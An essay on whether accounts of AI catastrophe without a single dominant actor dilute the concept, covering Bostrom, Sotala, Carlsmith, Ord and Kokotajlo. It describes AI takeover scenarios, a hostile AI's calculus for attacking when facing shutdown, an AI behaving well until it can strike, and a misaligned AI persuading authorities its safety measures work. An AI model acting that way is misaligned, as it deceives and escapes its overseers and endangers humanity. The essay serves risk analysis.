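# Whether alternatives to decisive strategic advantage dilute the concept of AI catastrophe

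## Decisive strategic advantage and the case for looking beyond it

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines far surpassed human intelligence. The idea has since played a large part in the argument that AI could ruin the future for everyone. In that argument, the danger depends heavily on whether one actor can get far enough ahead to impose its will on the rest.

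Other writers now describe an AI catastrophe in which no one seizes control. In their accounts, people lose the ability to steer events before anyone notices, many smaller harms add up, or people gradually lose influence as machines take over the work. These accounts may describe other ways of reaching the same disaster, or something milder under the same name. To tell which, it helps to know the original idea and where it falls short.

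### How one project could pull ahead

Bostrom's argument has three steps. First, an AI that reaches superintelligence before any rival might gain a decisive strategic advantage and could then form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Second, the orthogonality thesis holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a very capable system might care only about calculating the digits of pi. Third, the instrumental convergence thesis holds that, whatever its final goal, an agent will usually do better with more resources and fewer threats, and humans are both a possible threat and a source of useful atoms. Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. The argument needs the decisive strategic advantage because that is how one AI's goals could determine everyone's fate. Without it, a badly designed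 AI would still be dangerous, but other actors could resist it.

Whether anyone gets that far ahead depends mostly on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish it before the next one starts. If it lasts years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom looked at six technologies that the superpowers raced to build in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by one to sixty months. Those gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

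In a takeoff of intermediate speed, a modest lead can still be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose a system takes nine months to reach the "crossover", the point at which it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and another three months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The same lead gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If capability doubles every $d$ months, a project that is $L$ months ahead is $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead therefore makes it about 26 percent more capable if the doubling time is 18 months, and 64 times as capable if the doubling time is one month.

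A soft takeoff, by contrast, is a transition that is fast by historical standards but continuous and spread over many actors, like a much faster Industrial Revolution. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, for an incremental path to fairly stable machines that never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. The wider sense is more useful because it allows for AI that speeds up AI research in many places at once. A soft takeoff leads most naturally to a multipolar scenario, in which many AI systems, firms or states share power and none can dominate the rest.

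The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted early on that a small group would pull far ahead of everyone else. In a passage he contributed to Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he observed that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this conceivable but unlikely. More recently, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale extrapolated from large language models to a takeoff of months to years, called this slow, and inferred that one project is less likely to gain a massive lead. But much of that range counts as moderate on Bostrom's scale, and Bostrom thought that in a moderate takeoff, whether one project gains such a lead could easily go either way. The trend in language models therefore weakens the case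 for a lone winner but doesn't rule one out.

### Having the advantage and using it

A decisive strategic advantage is a capability. Its holder may never use it, or may use it well.

Bostrom's historical example is the United States after 1945, which for a few years "may have had, or been in a position to achieve", a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who wanted the country to launch or threaten a first strike. The government instead proposed the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear technology. Stalin rejected it, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and no singleton emerged. Bostrom lists several constraints on human groups in such a position. They dislike staking everything on a gamble, observe moral limits, and cannot foresee the consequences, and conquest is expensive. Conspirators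 also have to fear each other, because if sixty people out of a hundred can seize power, thirty-five of the sixty can later turn on the other twenty-five. He expected most of these constraints to work less well on a superintelligent AI.

Even full use of the advantage need not be a disaster. A singleton, in Bostrom's sense, could be a democracy. He imagines a country so far ahead that it persuades the populations of other states to disarm, then replaces arms races with a fair and representative world government. He doubts that anyone could make a cogent moral objection to this. Some readers will object to the means, which include an extremely effective propaganda campaign. Many will doubt that anyone with such power would stay benevolent, but that is a doubt about how likely the scenario is. If it did happen, an actor would have dominated the world without a catastrophe following.

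Later writers have revised the definition. For Pimpale, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage only if it has both the ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. Under this definition, a pathogen designed to kill 99 percent of humanity might give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) leaves out willingness and distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing against any adversary, while one with an "overwhelming" advantage would also suffer negligible losses. Pimpale's version is useful for forecasting what governments will do, but Bostrom's original definition is more useful for judging how dangerous the power itself is, because it better separates power from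 intention.

### Catastrophe without domination

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk* defines an existential catastrophe by its outcome, with no reference to an attacker or ruler. Either intelligent life from Earth dies out early, or it suffers "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In the second case, people live on but have permanently lost the prospect of a good future. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) has a close equivalent, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

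The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), imagines an AI that launches an attack calculated to destroy human civilisation. The attack succeeds but also destroys the AI. Nobody dominates anything afterwards, so the case falls outside decisive strategic advantage as Bostrom defined it, yet it would be very odd to deny that it was a catastrophe.

An AI able to kill everyone would not necessarily be able to take power by threatening to do so. During the Cold War, each superpower could have devastated the other, but neither could dictate to the other. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes the general point that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

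A hostile AI might not wait until it could win, either. Sotala's chapter, which also appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024), takes over a simple rule from a 2010 model by Shulman. Let $P$ be the probability that an attack succeeds and $U$ the value the AI expects from each outcome. A rational AI attacks if

$$P \times U(\text{success}) + (1-P) \times U(\text{failure}) > U(\text{cooperation}).$$

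If an AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 60, it attacks only when its chance of success is above 60 percent. If a rival AI may strike first, or the programmers are about to shut the system down, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5 percent is enough. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala describes a world full of such desperate AIs, whose attacks do catastrophic damage before people contain them. So a multipolar scenario has no single conqueror, but it can make an early attack more attractive.

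For these reasons Sotala proposed a lower threshold, the *major* strategic advantage, which is enough power to pose a catastrophic risk. By catastrophic he means serious harm on a global scale, with at least ten million deaths. He conceded that planning for the strongest possible AI is sensible and conservative. But it can make the whole case for caution look irrelevant to anyone who finds world domination far-fetched, and a defence that prevents domination might still not prevent mass death.

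The proposal, however, makes two changes at once. It drops the requirement of domination, and it lowers the severity from the end of humanity's prospects to the death of roughly one in eight hundred people now alive. The self-destroying attacker is a good reason for the first change but doesn't support the second. Sotala acknowledges the difference in severity. He uses a separate word for the lesser disaster and argues separately that it could throw institutions into turmoil and so help bring on a worse one. A less careful writer could use the argument for the first change to justify both.

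### The concept in state strategy

The concept of decisive strategic advantage is still in regular use, especially among people who write about great-power rivalry. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because automated AI research will turn a small lead into an insurmountable one and the resulting weapons will neutralise opponents easily. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace but expect the builders to lose control of what they build. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect machines to do much of the work people do now, while geopolitics and the economy keep their basic shape. Only the dominance doctrine requires a single winner. The paper's list of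 routes to extinction or permanent subjugation includes both a sudden takeover by one system and a gradual handover of control to many.

Advocates of an American race for advanced AI seldom use Bostrom's phrase. Mateusz, writing in 2025 for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds the same idea in two other phrases, "decisive economic and military advantage", used by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "robust military superiority", used by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's phrase matches only loosely, since a coalition with robust military superiority might still face rivals able to retaliate. Mateusz doubts that the United States could get such an advantage in time to justify the race, and cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a far stronger power failed to impose its will. Someone can share this doubt and still fear AI, because a system might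 be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation without being a tool that one government can reliably use against another.

Arguments about deterrence depend on what a rival believes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have argued that states will sabotage any competitor's bid for superintelligence, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Delaney splits the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost totally disempowered (about 70 percent). The second is that, if so, China will act strongly enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent). The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). The probability that all three hold is about 25 percent. On this reasoning, the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage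 could cause a war even if nobody could ever obtain one.

Delaney counts China as near-totally disempowered if the Communist Party falls or if the country is no longer a great power. Ceasing to be a great power is a loss of standing that a government may dread enough to fight over, but it is far less severe than extinction.

### Accounts without a conqueror

The wider framings cover what could go wrong if no one ever pulls ahead. One of Sotala's scenarios already outlines such a case. Companies, governments and individuals hand one function after another to AI systems because it benefits them, until the AIs make all the decisions and too much depends on them for people to stop using them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2019 was still arguing that a soft takeoff could produce a decisive strategic advantage, later turned to points of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the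 risk from AI. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative risk, in which smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse. Jan Kulveit and colleagues write about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Another approach, graded control, treats human control over the future as a matter of degree, while older accounts treat it as something people either have or lose.

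These accounts dilute the word "catastrophe" only if they extend it to outcomes less severe than those that gave it its force. Identifying a new cause of an equally terrible outcome does not do this. Residents who learn that their town can flood from the river as well as from the sea still mean the same thing by "flood", but they would be changing its meaning if they began to count damp cellars as floods.

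Alternatives to decisive strategic advantage may also make claims about AI risk harder to test. A cluster of evenly matched rivals would refute the prediction that one project will outstrip all others within months of a takeoff. But a slow loss of influence can look like ordinary economic and political change for years, and people who predict one can always move the turning point further ahead. Part of the older account is hard to test too. Bostrom argued that an AI with hostile goals would behave well until it was strong enough to strike. If so, observers can learn very little from a long record of good behaviour about whether an AI is hostile.

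## What would count as diluting the concept

In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that many of his field's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying, trauma and addiction, had grown to cover much more than they once did. He distinguished horizontal expansion, in which a concept comes to cover new kinds of case, from vertical expansion, in which it comes to cover milder ones. The concept of bullying expanded horizontally when it came to include harassment by text message, and it would expand vertically if people also began to call a single rude remark bullying.

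Haslam drew his distinction for psychology and did not apply it to AI, but it carries over easily. Adding a new cause of an equally bad outcome expands "catastrophe" horizontally. Including a less bad outcome expands it vertically, and only this dilutes the concept. Haslam counts both as creep, but they differ here because "existential catastrophe" gets its force from how bad the outcome is. Someone who would support drastic precautions against extinction has no reason to withdraw that support on learning that extinction might come slowly, or through many AI systems instead of one. They would have good reason to withdraw it if "catastrophe" also covered much smaller harms, such as a bad decade for office workers.

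### Applying the test

The test is whether the outcome, described without saying how it came about, is about as bad as extinction. If it is, the framing passes, however unfamiliar the route. If the outcome is milder, the framing dilutes the concept only if the writer calls that outcome the catastrophe, rather than a step on the way to one. For example, Delaney, writing on deterrence, counts China as almost totally disempowered if it stops being a great power. Calling that an existential catastrophe would dilute the term, but saying that fear of it might start a nuclear war, and that the war might end civilisation, would not, because the catastrophe would be the end of civilisation.

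The test helps less when outcomes differ in kind. Thoughtful people will disagree about whether a world in which everyone lives comfortably, but no human decides anything important, is as bad as extinction. No definition of dilution can settle that question, but they can at least use one to see that they disagree about the value of an outcome and not about how AI will develop.

Some writers on existential risk observe the distinction in practice. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, calls his set of risks "diverse" but "exclusive". It includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia, but leaves out new dark ages, which would be terrible but would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. A post written for Convergence Analysis about Ord's definitions uses the phrase "concept creep". Its author objects to calling events "existential" if they would leave much of humanity's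 potential intact, but accepts that an existential catastrophe could be slow or go unnoticed.

### Four different questions

The newer framings answer different questions, and part of the dispute comes from treating them as rival answers to one. Suppose that over thirty years banks, courts and ministries hand most of their decisions to AI systems from a dozen competing firms, and that the arrangement ends in ruin. Decisive strategic advantage is about who could dominate, and here nobody could. The point of no return is about when it became too late to change course, perhaps in year twelve, when the last officials who could run the courts without the systems retired. Accumulative risk is about how the ruin came about, with frauds, outages and disputed rulings wearing away public trust until a banking failure brought everything down. Graded control is about how much control people had lost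 at each stage. Just before the collapse, they might still have run their town councils but had no say over interest rates or war.

All four answers can be true at once, so evidence for one framing is not necessarily evidence against another. For example, a proof that no firm could ever dominate the rest would answer only the first question.

Some of the framings are easier to dilute than others, though. The first concerns a capability and the second a date, and neither fixes how bad the outcome has to be. A writer could still misuse the second by treating the date as the disaster itself, even though people who can no longer reduce a risk may be lucky and escape it. Accumulative risk sets a high bar. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the disruptions that cause the catastrophe are mild, but they have to end in "unrecoverable collapse". Only graded control is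 directly about the amount of loss, and its scale has no natural point at which catastrophe begins, so anyone who uses it has to choose a point and defend it.

### How much has to be lost

Whether anyone has diluted the concept of catastrophe depends on what it covered before. The simplest definition counts only extinction. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) tries this definition first and gives an example to show why it fails. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. If only extinction counts, the catastrophe is the eruption. But most of the damage came when the regime took hold, because after that something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

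Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe happens when the regime begins, because the definition also counts the permanent loss of humanity's potential. His first version, from 2002 and quoted in the post for Convergence Analysis, already covered outcomes that drastically and permanently reduce that potential. By the test above, moving from extinction alone to Bostrom's definition expands the concept horizontally, because permanent tyranny is a different kind of case and the example gives a reason to think it is about as great a loss.

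The accepted bar for how much potential must be lost is very high. Ord leaves the exact threshold vague but requires, in a passage quoted in the post for Convergence Analysis, that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The post's author would make this more explicit by writing "the vast majority" into the definition. He proposes a separate category for smaller permanent losses, "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that these can still be important.

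In another respect the bar is low. Ord says that if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far, anything that locks in the current state of civilisation is an existential catastrophe, even if nobody dies or becomes worse off than they are today. He compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer at once, but may have lost most of what its life could have been.

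Readers who associate catastrophe with mass death may feel that Ord has already diluted the word. They have a point about ordinary usage, but their objection applies to Bostrom and Ord as well as to later writers on AI. The accepted scale measures how much of the future's promise is lost. A scenario in which people stay fed, housed and entertained can therefore still be a full existential catastrophe if nearly all of that promise is gone. A loss of influence, even one people find humiliating, does not count if the promise remains mostly intact.

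### Whether a catastrophe needs a decisive moment

Ord's wording seems to exclude some of the wider framings for a different reason. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes to argue for a second kind of pathway, Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events whose combined effect is bad. He adds that a true catastrophe must be the moment that decides human history, the point at which humanity failed. Taken literally, this rules out a decline with no decisive moment, even if it has the same outcome as an extinction-level war.

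The passage requires one decisive event, but it doesn't require the event to be sudden or conspicuous. Kasirzadeh's "decisive" hypothesis adds the word "abrupt". Elsewhere in the book, Ord allows for delay. He worries that people now living could all but lock in a climate disaster that arrives much later, and he says that the present could still be the time of the existential catastrophe. His estimate of the risk over the next hundred years includes delayed disasters whose point of no return falls within the century.

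Ord expects sudden disasters from AI. *The Precipice* contrasts nuclear weapons, which pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe, with climate change, "a gradual, continuous process", and he expects the dangers from new technologies to be more like those from nuclear weapons. He has in mind sudden breakthroughs and the actions of a few people. But someone can reject this forecast and keep his definition.

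For a slow decline, the question is whether there is a point at which the future was lost. Often there will be, even if nobody can identify it until long afterwards. A society that gradually forgets how to run its own power grid may pass that point on the day the last competent engineer dies. In other declines, the chance of recovery might fall from 90 percent to 1 percent over a century, with no single year making much difference. It is unclear whether Ord's wording covers these cases. A strict reader would say that no existential catastrophe had taken place, even though recovery had become very unlikely.

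That result is strange, but requiring a single event does have a use. Without that requirement, someone could add up a pandemic, a recession and a lost war, each of which people would recover from, and call the sum an existential catastrophe because it was bad overall. The sensible fix is to drop the single-event requirement and keep the requirement that very little potential remains. Dropping both would dilute the concept, but dropping only the first allows more routes to catastrophe without counting less severe outcomes.

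### What expected value changes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached their own definition through a second example, in which the regime leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If people never escape, entering the regime was clearly the disaster, but if they do, the loss wasn't permanent and it's unclear how to classify it under Bostrom's definition. They concluded that potential "isn't binary", and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability, where "value" means whatever people care about and want.

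Under this definition, one history can contain several existential catastrophes. The first comes when the regime takes over and people lose most of the expected value. If the hope of escape later disappears, they lose most of what remained, which is a second catastrophe. If they escape instead, the gain is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an "existential eucatastrophe".

One might expect a definition that treats potential as a matter of degree to cope well with gradual decline. It copes only in part. Suppose that the expected value of the future falls by 5 percent a year. After $n$ years the remaining fraction is

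$$0.95^{\,n},$$

which after fifty years is about 8 percent. People have lost more than nine-tenths of the value of the future, but no year took more than a twentieth of what was left at the time. If an event has to fit within a year, no existential catastrophe has occurred. If the whole half-century counts as one event, there has been an enormous one. The definition doesn't say how long an event can last, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord lean towards events that someone could date. When they discuss planets on which life might have arisen but never did, they find it unnatural to speak of a catastrophe stretched over billions of years.

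The switch to expected value also means that an increase in risk can count as an existential catastrophe before any ruin occurs. Suppose a policy mistake raises the chance of permanent ruin from 10 percent to 60 percent. If ruin is worth nothing and the alternative is a full, flourishing future, the expected value falls from 90 to 40 percent of the maximum, a loss of more than half. On a generous reading of "large fraction", the mistake is already an existential catastrophe, even though people still have a 40 percent chance of a flourishing future. It is not yet one by the standard in Ord's later book. The two definitions would usually agree if "large" were set at nine-tenths, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord give no figure, so a writer could lower the bar without changing the wording.

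Defining catastrophe as a loss of humanity's "potential" still requires these choices. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. One option is to measure it by the best future still open. But a very good future is open even to a totalitarian regime, because its rulers could choose it if they wanted, however unlikely they are to want it. By that measure, humanity has lost very little potential under the regime. Almost no gradual loss of control to AI would count as a catastrophe either, as long as people could in principle still agree to switch the machines off.

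The other option is to use probabilities, but then bad news can look like a catastrophe. If astronomers discover that the universe is much smaller than people thought, the expected value of the future drops, though nothing has happened to humanity. Cotton-Barratt and Ord can avoid this particular problem because they specify objective probabilities, and the universe was always that small. But then someone must make sense of objective probabilities for unique historical events.

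The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a more refined version in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She would take a person's evidence-based probabilities and "image" them on the event, which roughly means moving the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the event happens. This is meant to capture what an event would bring about rather than what it would be a sign of. Greaves also suggests that potential, on its best interpretation, amounts to expected value, though she says her argument for this is not watertight. If she is right, a gradual decline poses the same difficulty for both definitions because of the word "event".

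### Disempowerment as a separate premise

These definitions leave open whether losing control to AI would itself destroy most of humanity's potential. Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this one of six premises in the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
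|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand the uses of power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
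| 5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His overall estimate was therefore about 5 percent, which he raised to more than 10 percent in May 2022. He was unsure of the original numbers, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

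None of Carlsmith's premises requires one system to dominate the world. His concern is that humans end up without power, "whether at the hands of one AI system, or many". Chimpanzees already lack power in this sense, although no single human or institution rules the Earth. His argument extends the older one horizontally, by adding another route to the same result.

In the table, vertical extension would mean using "catastrophe" for the fourth premise, which concerns a trillion dollars of damage. That is roughly the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, and Carlsmith stresses how far it is from the disempowerment of humanity. Someone who used the word this way would report a risk of 14 percent where Carlsmith reported 5, while agreeing with him about what might happen.

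The sixth premise is about disempowerment that is permanent, affects nearly everyone, and is unintentional, in that people lose control of AI systems that then force the outcome on them. Carlsmith thinks sharing power with AI could turn out to be the right path, provided people choose it knowingly. The 95 percent therefore doesn't apply to every arrangement in which machines make important decisions, and still less to one in which humans keep a smaller share of influence in a richer world.

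Carlsmith left 5 percent for the possibility that humanity's loss of power would not be so bad for the future. He thinks it is a bad reason for optimism that very intelligent systems might converge on good goals because those goals are objectively right. He finds other possibilities harder to assess, such as cooperation among advanced agents, or AI systems that have happy experiences of their own or share some human values. He admits, "I haven't thought about this one very much". So the 95 percent is a first guess, and it would be a mistake to cite it as established.

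Even so, stating a premise with little argument is safer than building the conclusion into a definition. If a writer defines existential catastrophe as the loss of human control, the probability that such a loss is catastrophic is 100 percent by definition. A reader who expects AI systems to build a good future can then only reject the definition. If the claim is a premise instead, that reader can assign it a lower probability. Putting Carlsmith's sixth premise at 50 percent, for example, lowers his total from 5.1 to 2.7 percent and shows where the two disagree. Someone who thinks self-government is most of what makes a human future worthwhile can put the premise close to certainty, but they have to say why. An argument about how bad the future could be doesn't need a fixed threshold, such as a number of deaths, though laws may need one so that courts can apply them.

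Later work still separates disempowerment from existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists them as two claims, matching Carlsmith's fifth and sixth premises. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) takes up an argument by the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment" and finds that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

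If Bales is right, the two premises can safely be combined only if "disempowerment" means the same thing in both. Suppose that disempowerment in a mild sense has an 80 percent chance of following from the fourth premise, but only a 20 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe. The overall probability of existential catastrophe is then about 2 percent. A writer who combines the 80 percent for the mild sense with Carlsmith's 95 percent for the severe one will get 10 percent. This dilutes the concept of catastrophe and makes the estimate nearly five times too high, even if the writer never redefines "catastrophe".

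## Points of no return

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the older idea of a decisive strategic advantage before he wrote about points of no return. Many people who expected a soft takeoff, at 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, thought it ruled out such an advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted their forecast but argued that such an advantage was still possible. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would become able to take over the world.

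### How a small lead could be enough

The argument starts from Kokotajlo's view that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one state could have conquered the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a modern fighter plane could shoot down planes thirty years older until it ran out of ammunition. No state ever had the chance, because none got thirty years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, thirty years' worth of it takes between 0.3 and 3 years, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

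A project would also have to maintain its lead. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo expected an AI project to do better, because a company leaks less than a whole economy and because people would go on leaking and spying at roughly today's rate even as research accelerated. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. The project also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors were already willing to fund AI companies through years of losses.

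Critics objected that one project could pull ahead like this only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish them for everyone to use or hoard them for itself. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if the others together discover far more. If more ideas mean faster research, its lead keeps growing.

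### Ideas and clock time

A few months later Kokotajlo noticed a mistake, which he explained in January 2021 in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is to count the ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is to ask how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present position. Roughly,

$$T = \frac{H}{v},$$

where $T$ is the lead in years, $H$ is the lead in ideas and $v$ is the number of ideas the rival gains each year. If the leader is 300 ideas ahead and the rival gains 100 a year, the lead is three years. If research everywhere then speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can cover the same distance in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs a lead of 3,000 ideas.

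Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the gap stays at three seconds. This happens in the toy model if every project hoards all its discoveries. He thought it more realistic that the leader would make perhaps 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and get the rest from public research. In that case, most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars equally, and the front car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks dramatically in time.

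One reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo conceded that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". But the problem remains even if the lead is measured in ideas. The historical argument implies that a project needs a lead of about thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace, so a project that starts with three years' worth has to multiply its lead by ten. Kokotajlo compared this to turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

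He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a more widely distributed takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely. He still thought one company might gain such an advantage if it started out doing 30 percent of the important research. It might also take over a government through lobbying, without fighting it.

Kokotajlo has not given up on the idea since. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that the leading AI country probably could outgrow all the others, but only with a concerted effort to stop them copying its technology. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that human engineers would still take months or years to copy a product, by which time it would be obsolete. He argued that with progress at 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would be like a fifty-year lead in military technology. Davidson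 pointed out that the engineers would have AI too, and Kokotajlo agreed that copying would speed up if their AI was about as good as the leader's. So the flaw in his 2019 argument matters much less when one country's AI is far better than everyone else's than when many projects advance together.

### When it becomes too late

In the same 2021 review, Kokotajlo wrote that he had come to focus less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return, though he didn't say the mistake was the reason. In the scenario he now found most plausible, many powerful AI systems join together and overthrow the human order in something like a coup, with no single winner.

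Kokotajlo introduced the concept in October 2020 in *The date of AI Takeover*, which defined the point of no return as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was thinking about career plans. Someone who spends ten years preparing to work on AI safety has wasted the effort if it is too late to help after five, even if no AI rules the world by then. Two months later, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* put the threshold at losing "most of our ability to reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo added that this probably wouldn't happen in a day, but gradually over an extended period.

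In one of his examples, a laboratory has a superhuman AI that it cannot align, its competitors are about to release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AIs may need years to conquer anything, but nobody can stop them anymore. In another, a misaligned AI only has to persuade the authorities that its safety measures work and that the critics are paranoid, which many respected people will be saying anyway.

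Other cases don't require an AI with goals of its own. Persuasion tools might make politics so tribal that governments can no longer take AI risk seriously. Research tools might also spread the means of mass destruction so widely that someone uses them, by accident or on purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption may be enough.

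Kokotajlo also gave a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, although world economic growth had barely begun to accelerate. He thought that by then non-Europeans could do little to affect which cultures would dominate the world, whereas in the year 1000 that had still been undecided. People watching economic statistics for signs of this would have noticed it far too late.

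### Risk and leverage

Suppose AI has a 30 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if people do nothing more to prevent one, and the best feasible effort would cut this to 10 percent. People then have 20 percentage points of leverage. Some years later, AI companies have become so powerful that the best feasible effort would only cut the risk to 29 percent. People have lost 19 of their 20 points of leverage, so they have passed the point of no return. But the risk if they do nothing more is still 30 percent, so there will probably be no such catastrophe.

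How much this raises the estimated risk depends on what people would otherwise have done. A forecaster who had expected them to make the best possible effort would have to raise the estimate from 10 percent to 29, while one who had expected them to do nothing would have no reason to change it.

Suppose instead that researchers solve most of the technical problem, and the risk falls to 2 percent. People have again lost their ability to reduce the risk further, this time because little of it is left. By Kokotajlo's definition they have passed the point of no return, even though there is a 98 percent chance that things go well.

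He clearly didn't have this case in mind. Elsewhere in the 2020 post he describes the point of no return as the date when people have significantly less influence over the future than they used to. That wording might exclude this case, because people who have learned to make AI safe may have plenty of influence. A simple fix would be to add that the remaining risk must be high.

The name also sounds more final than the definition requires. In *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues define a point of no return as a climate state beyond which a given consequence is inevitable, even if people reduce its causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* uses the phrase in a similarly strict sense for AI, to mean a point after which humanity could never regain control once it had lost it. In Kokotajlo's sense, however,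 people can pass the point of no return and never suffer the disaster.

### Whose ability counts

One commenter on *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. The commenter gave the example of a falling one-kilogram ball, which gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net that can hold 49 units will stop it at any time in the first five seconds, and a net twice as strong will stop it in the first ten, so the deadline for catching the ball depends on the net. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had tied the point to a "we", a group that has some influence now and could later lose it.

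But the "we" in his original definition is "AI risk reducers", a small community. Suppose a new government stops listening to safety researchers but sets up an inspectorate with the power to close data centres. The researchers have lost most of their leverage, while humanity as a whole may have gained some. The researchers might reasonably change their career plans, but it would be wrong to tell everyone else that it is too late. In a claim about existential risk, "we" should include everyone who could act. The claim should also consider only what they might realistically do, since in theory someone could always write the code for a safe AI.

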